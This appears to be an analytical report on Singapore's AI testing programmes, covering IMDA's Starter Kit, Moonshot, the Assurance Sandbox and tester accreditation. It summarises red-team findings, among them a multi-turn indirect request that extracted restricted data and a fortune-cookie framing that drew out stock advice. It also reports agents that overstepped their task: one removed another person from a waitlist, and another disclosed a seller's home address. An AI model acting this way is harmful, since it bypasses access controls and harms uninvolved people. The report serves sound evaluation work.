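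The partners began with five categories of risk that closely match those in version 1.0, including bias. They then considered the safeguards the airline already had. One of these placed the user's question between two sets of instructions, so that the safety rules were repeated after the question. The partners concluded that inaccurate or incomplete answers were the main remaining concern, since a traveller with the wrong information about entry requirements could lose money.

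Resaro used 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered with misspellings, synonyms and the like. For each question, an LLM split the assistant's answer and the correct answer into separate claims. A second LLM, acting as judge, compared the two sets. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supports, and recall is the share of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included. If the correct answer contains four claims and the assistant makes three, two of them right, precision is 67% and recall is 50%. Resaro combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which would be about 57% in this example.

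That number measures how good the answer is but doesn't identify what went wrong, so Resaro added three measures of the components. One measured whether the document search had fetched irrelevant documents, and another whether it had missed necessary ones. The third, faithfulness, checked whether the documents supported the claims in the answer. If the search had found the right page and the answer still contained an unsupported claim, the developers would know to look at the LLM.

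Resaro published no scores, so its account shows how to test such an assistant but not how well this one performed. It acknowledged that its method counted every claim equally, so a missing visa requirement weighed no more than a missing detail about meals would. It also acknowledged that the measures ignored clarity, and it left running each question several times to future work. Like IMDA, it lets the deployer set the pass mark.

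### What Project Moonshot automates

Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source toolkit, can run some of the tests IMDA recommends. A user connects an application and picks a "cookbook", a set of tests for one risk. Moonshot then sends the prompts and scores the responses, using an LLM judge for some tests.

Version 1.0 added bias to the draft's four risks in January 2026. A month later, AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the toolkit's documentation, still described the original four. IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for bias because it considers the definition of fairness specific to each use.

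The available tests were mostly generic. The hallucination tests consisted of 17,487 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and 276 multiple-choice or true/false questions about Singapore. These measure what an LLM knows, but most of the pilot's applications answered from documents that the deployer supplied. IMDA warns that multiple-choice questions alone give no meaningful result for a chatbot that converses freely. The only test for data disclosure was a set of 100 privacy prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, which IMDA says do not test directly for leaks.

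The tests for undesirable content were a better match because many applications share the same risks. They included sets of 100 MLCommons prompts on subjects such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, as well as 59 questions about culturally and legally sensitive situations in Singapore.

In version 1.0, IMDA promised five regional benchmarks of its own:

| Benchmark | Planned release in Moonshot |
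|---|---|
| Singapore Factuality | By 2026 |
| Singapore Legal | By 2026 |
| Singapore Undesirable Content | By 2026 |
| ASEAN Factuality | Progressively from 2026 |
| ASEAN Undesirable Content | Progressively from 2026 |

ASEAN stands for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. None of the five appeared under these names in the February 2026 documentation. For harmful content in Singapore's languages, IMDA pointed deployers to existing alternatives, including GovTech's RabakBench, which covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

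Moonshot automates sending prompts and collecting scores. The deployer still has to choose which risks to test, set the thresholds and write tests specific to its application. The pilot's participants found these tasks the hardest.

### Extending the guidelines to agents

Version 1.0 deals mainly with applications that produce text. An AI agent can also use tools and act for its user, such as by sending messages or making bookings. Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026. IMDA was already building on the Starter Kit to develop testing guidelines for agents, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) in its announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

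IMDA released the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and the logs of what the agent did.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and retest it.

The main change from version 1.0 is the focus on how an agent reaches its result. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made. They also check whether it kept within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

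IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave recent examples of why this matters. An agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have missed this. Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a seller on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. If its task was to arrange a purchase, it might have seemed to be doing well.

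Chee reported that IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for safety risks, also contributed. The pilot had included few agentic applications, but some of its testers could not trace what happened inside an application. This problem will matter more with agents, because without a record of an agent's steps a tester can judge only the result.

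## The sandbox, tester accreditation and influence on assurance norms

When the pilot ended in May 2025, its participants told the organisers what they still lacked. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* groups their answers into four requests:

1. Shared practice, including training on the risks and chances to compare experiences, for example of the best metrics for translation quality.
2. Standards for every stage of testing, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result.
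3. Accreditation of testing firms and testing software.
4. Automation, with test environments that have stable interfaces and tools that smaller companies can afford.

The request for standards was the most demanding. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted results from different tools and vendors to be comparable. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro thought formally accrediting vendors and their methods could help. Both firms later gained accreditation.

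Besides the Starter Kit, the organisers set up a permanent sandbox and an accreditation scheme, and made good progress on shared practice. Early in 2026, 220 deployers, testers, policymakers and researchers attended a community event where participants described their tests, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world* (2026).

### How the Sandbox works

Josephine Teo, the digital minister, announced the Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. She said that companies were using untested AI applications on people who would not use household appliances or vehicles that had not been properly tested. Siew (2025) reported in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that she hoped industry would start "soft" standards that formal ones could later build on.

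Despite its name, the Sandbox does not provide a software environment. Testing takes place on the deployer's or the tester's own systems. The AI Verify Foundation describes the process as follows:

1. A deployer or testing firm applies to join. Deployers start with the Starter Kit to work out what to test.
2. The organisers assess the application.
3. The organisers introduce deployers and testers to each other, and the two sides agree commercial terms.
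4. Each pair completes the tests and writes a case study within three months.
5. The pair submits the case study for publication.

The pilot took one group of companies through a fixed timetable, but companies can join the Sandbox at any time. Each application must teach the organisers something new, for example by having an agentic design or involving a risk or industry that the pilot did not cover. This requirement keeps the case studies varied but does little to make them comparable. The organisers would need two testers to test the same application to see whether they reach the same result, but each of the 13 applications published in 2026 had only one tester.

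Singaporean regulators can also take part, at least as observers, to inform their own requirements for AI testing. Participants can decline to have them there. The Sandbox does not give regulatory approval to any application.

The organisers charge nothing for guidance or introductions, but testers may charge for their work. In July 2025 the AI Verify Foundation said that it and IMDA were working towards covering part of that fee for deployers, on conditions that would include testing in Singapore. Deployers choose their testers and pay at least some of any fee, so a testing firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to test leniently. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so, because the results stay confidential.

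By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The Sandbox's web page still gives the same total. AI Verify Foundation's list of case studies shows that 17 of the 30 come from the pilot, which leaves 13 for the Sandbox. Three deployers from the pilot (Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and NCS) came back, each with a different tester.

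### Results from the Sandbox's case studies

Some of the new case studies report results in more detail than most of the pilot's did. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes an internal chatbot at the Singaporean property group City Developments Limited (CDL). Managers use it to look up business figures, but they may see only the areas of data that match their role. One AI agent checks the user's role and passes the question to another agent, which fetches the data. Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of data.

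The chatbot generally blocked direct requests for restricted data. In a new session, it also refused an indirectly worded request from Knovel. But when Knovel started another session with several legitimate questions and then made the same indirect request, the chatbot complied. Neither the legitimate questions nor the indirect wording was enough by itself. A test that used only single prompts would have missed this fault.

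Knovel also found that the chatbot gave inconsistent figures, though the case study's main example is weak. The chatbot gave the average remaining lease for one property as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 years in another. The second figure rounds to the first, although the case study describes the gap as more than a rounding difference. The chatbot also sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure existed, which is more worrying.

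After CDL made repairs, Knovel reran the tests. The chatbot no longer revealed the restricted data and its figures were consistent, but it now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had done so before the repairs. Knovel found a similar problem at Nanyang Technological University, where medical students practise on a voicebot that plays a patient. After repairs, the voicebot resisted manipulation better, but its handling of English and Chinese became unstable, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*. Without retesting, both deployers might have launched a product with a new fault.

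AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* covers an assistant that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits at KBTG, the technology arm of a Thai bank. The testing firm Vulcan made 1,276 test cases by combining 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters).

Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. They succeeded less often in Romanised Thai because the assistant failed to understand many of the prompts, not because it was well protected. The assistant handled well-known sensitive topics well, such as Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, but showed bias against people from rural areas. It was supposed to avoid giving recommendations, but it named specific securities when Vulcan asked it in Thai to write a fortune-cookie message about the best stocks to buy. Vulcan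 published no success rates and acknowledged that its sample was small, so the gap between Thai and English could be due to chance.

Asenion, formerly Fairly AI, used a stricter rule for deciding when to stop testing impress.ai's hiring assistant, which includes a chatbot that interviews candidates without human supervision. According to AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, Asenion stopped testing for a risk as soon as one attack succeeded, and rated that risk as high. Otherwise it continued until it could say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of attacks would succeed, which takes about 300 independent attacks with no successes. The rule ties the number of tests to a specific failure rate and confidence level, which the Starter Kit's suggested minimums do not. The pass rates remain unpublished.

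Testing took more work in these cases than in much of the pilot, where many pairs had needed 50 to 100 hours in total. The table includes the job-matching feature of the recruitment site JobStreet. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes AIDX's testing of the feature.

| Application | Deployer's effort | Tester's effort |
|---|---|---|
| CDL's management chatbot | About 50 hours | About 240 hours |
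| impress.ai's hiring assistant | About 100 hours | About 120 hours |
| JobStreet's job matching | 4 workdays | 40 workdays |
| Nanyang's medical voicebot | About 1 week | 30 days |

Some of this work was retesting, and some was getting access to the applications. Asenion could reach the interview chatbot only by logging in as a user, so the two companies had to write special software to test it at scale. They met weekly for four months, although the Sandbox allows three months for testing and the case study. At Nanyang, Knovel tested many variations by hand. The pilot's participants had asked for stable interfaces and more automation to avoid this kind of work.

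### Accrediting the testers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme, argued that businesses struggle to find capable testing firms because there is no clear definition of a qualified one, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria:

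| Criterion | What the Foundation assesses |
|---|---|
| Technical competence | Whether the firm can do the specific kinds of testing it claims to do, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit |
| Good standing | Its track record and its commitment to business activity in Singapore |
| Finances | Whether it is financially sustainable |
| Operations | Whether it has the capacity to do the work |
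| Business scope | Whether the services it advertises match its abilities |

Applicants pay no fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. The programme is open only to companies that offer testing as a service. It does not accredit testing software by itself, although the pilot's participants had also requested this.

AI TAP accredits firms, not the applications they test. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee that an application is safe. The test covers only the agreed risks and the application as it was at the time, not later changes or problems that arise when the application connects to other companies' systems. The buyer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AsiaOne reported that IMDA's Ng Cher Pong said the programme recognises firms for specific competencies, not for testing every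 type of AI system.

The published criteria do not include a trial in which several firms test the same application. Medical laboratories routinely compare their results this way, a practice called proficiency testing. Without such a trial, AI TAP can show that a firm is competent, but not that another accredited firm would reach the same result.

AI TAP also has a counterpart in cybersecurity. CREST, an international non-profit organisation, accredits firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. CREST's scheme deals with attacks such as prompt injection, while the guidelines behind AI TAP also cover faults that can occur without an attack, such as inaccurate answers and bias.

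### Competence or a head start?

On 14 October 2026, Ng named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had tested applications in the pilot, PwC through its wider network.

One explanation is that the pilot worked as its organisers had hoped, giving young firms real products to test, and that some became good enough to pass an assessment. AI TAP requires a relevant track record, and few firms elsewhere are likely to have had as much practice at testing other companies' generative AI applications. Taking part in the pilot did not guarantee accreditation, since most of its 16 specialist firms are not among the five accredited. Asenion had shown interest in May but was not in the first group.

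The early participants may also have gained an advantage under rules they had helped to shape. Their experience went into the Starter Kit, which the Foundation now uses to judge applicants. The Foundation also consulted industry on the scope of the assessment before AI TAP opened. Firms from the pilot then tested 12 of the Sandbox's 13 published applications, which added to their track records. Dynamo AI, which tested Fourtitude's chatbot, was the only new tester.

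These explanations are compatible, and it is impossible to tell from the list of five names which matters more. It would help to know how many firms applied, how many failed, and whether newcomers did worse than firms from the pilot. There is no fee, which makes it easier for newcomers to apply, and Ng encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply.

The requirement to do business in Singapore is a more obvious barrier to foreign firms. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes AIDX as a Singapore-based startup. Knovel is also Singaporean, PwC Singapore is the local member of its network, and Resaro has joint headquarters in Singapore and Munich, according to its *Grounding Legal Research*. The Sandbox can reasonably be called global because it accepts applications and testers from many countries, but AI TAP is better described as a national scheme that international firms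 can join if they commit to the Singaporean market.

### Influence on other organisations

There is good evidence that testers in the Sandbox use the Starter Kit. Vulcan based its six-step testing method on the kit and used that method to test KBTG's assistant in Thailand. Asenion used the kit together with the EU's AI Act and other frameworks. However, the organisers had asked participants to treat the kit as a baseline, so this does not show that firms outside the Sandbox would choose it.

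The strongest sign of wider influence is Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), published in July. It grew out of discussions in an international network of government AI institutes and presents an adapted version of the Starter Kit's process. It keeps the kit's comparative thresholds and hard gates, and gives more attention to building a realistic test environment, with the same tools and memory the application will have in use.

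This reuses the kit's ideas for an international audience, but the post appeared on the website of Singapore's own AI Safety Institute and does not show that another country's institute has adopted the process. Singapore AISI also lists the comparability of test results among the unsolved problems, more than a year after the pilot's participants asked for it.

Other links show contact or compatibility. In February 2026 Teo gave the opening speech at an event held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition working on assurance for AI agents. She said that assurance needs testing, standards and outside providers (Teo, 2026, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*). The speech shows that Singapore and Partnership on AI were talking, but not that the coalition had adopted anything from Singapore.

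Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the Sandbox aligns with eleven governance principles, which map to international frameworks. These include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company announcement on PR Newswire also describes IMDA's AI Verify Testing Framework, a separate document from the Starter Kit, as aligned with NIST's standards. This alignment saves work for companies that must satisfy several frameworks, but it shows Singapore following international norms, not NIST or ISO adopting Singapore's methods.

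Teo said in the same speech that formal standards for testing agents were still at a very early stage. Until they exist, companies need some other reason to pay for outside tests. She said that a company that can offer strong assurance of safety will stand out from its competitors and attract more interest in its products. This could work if customers can tell good test results from bad ones, but in the Sandbox a company can publish a case study without its scores.
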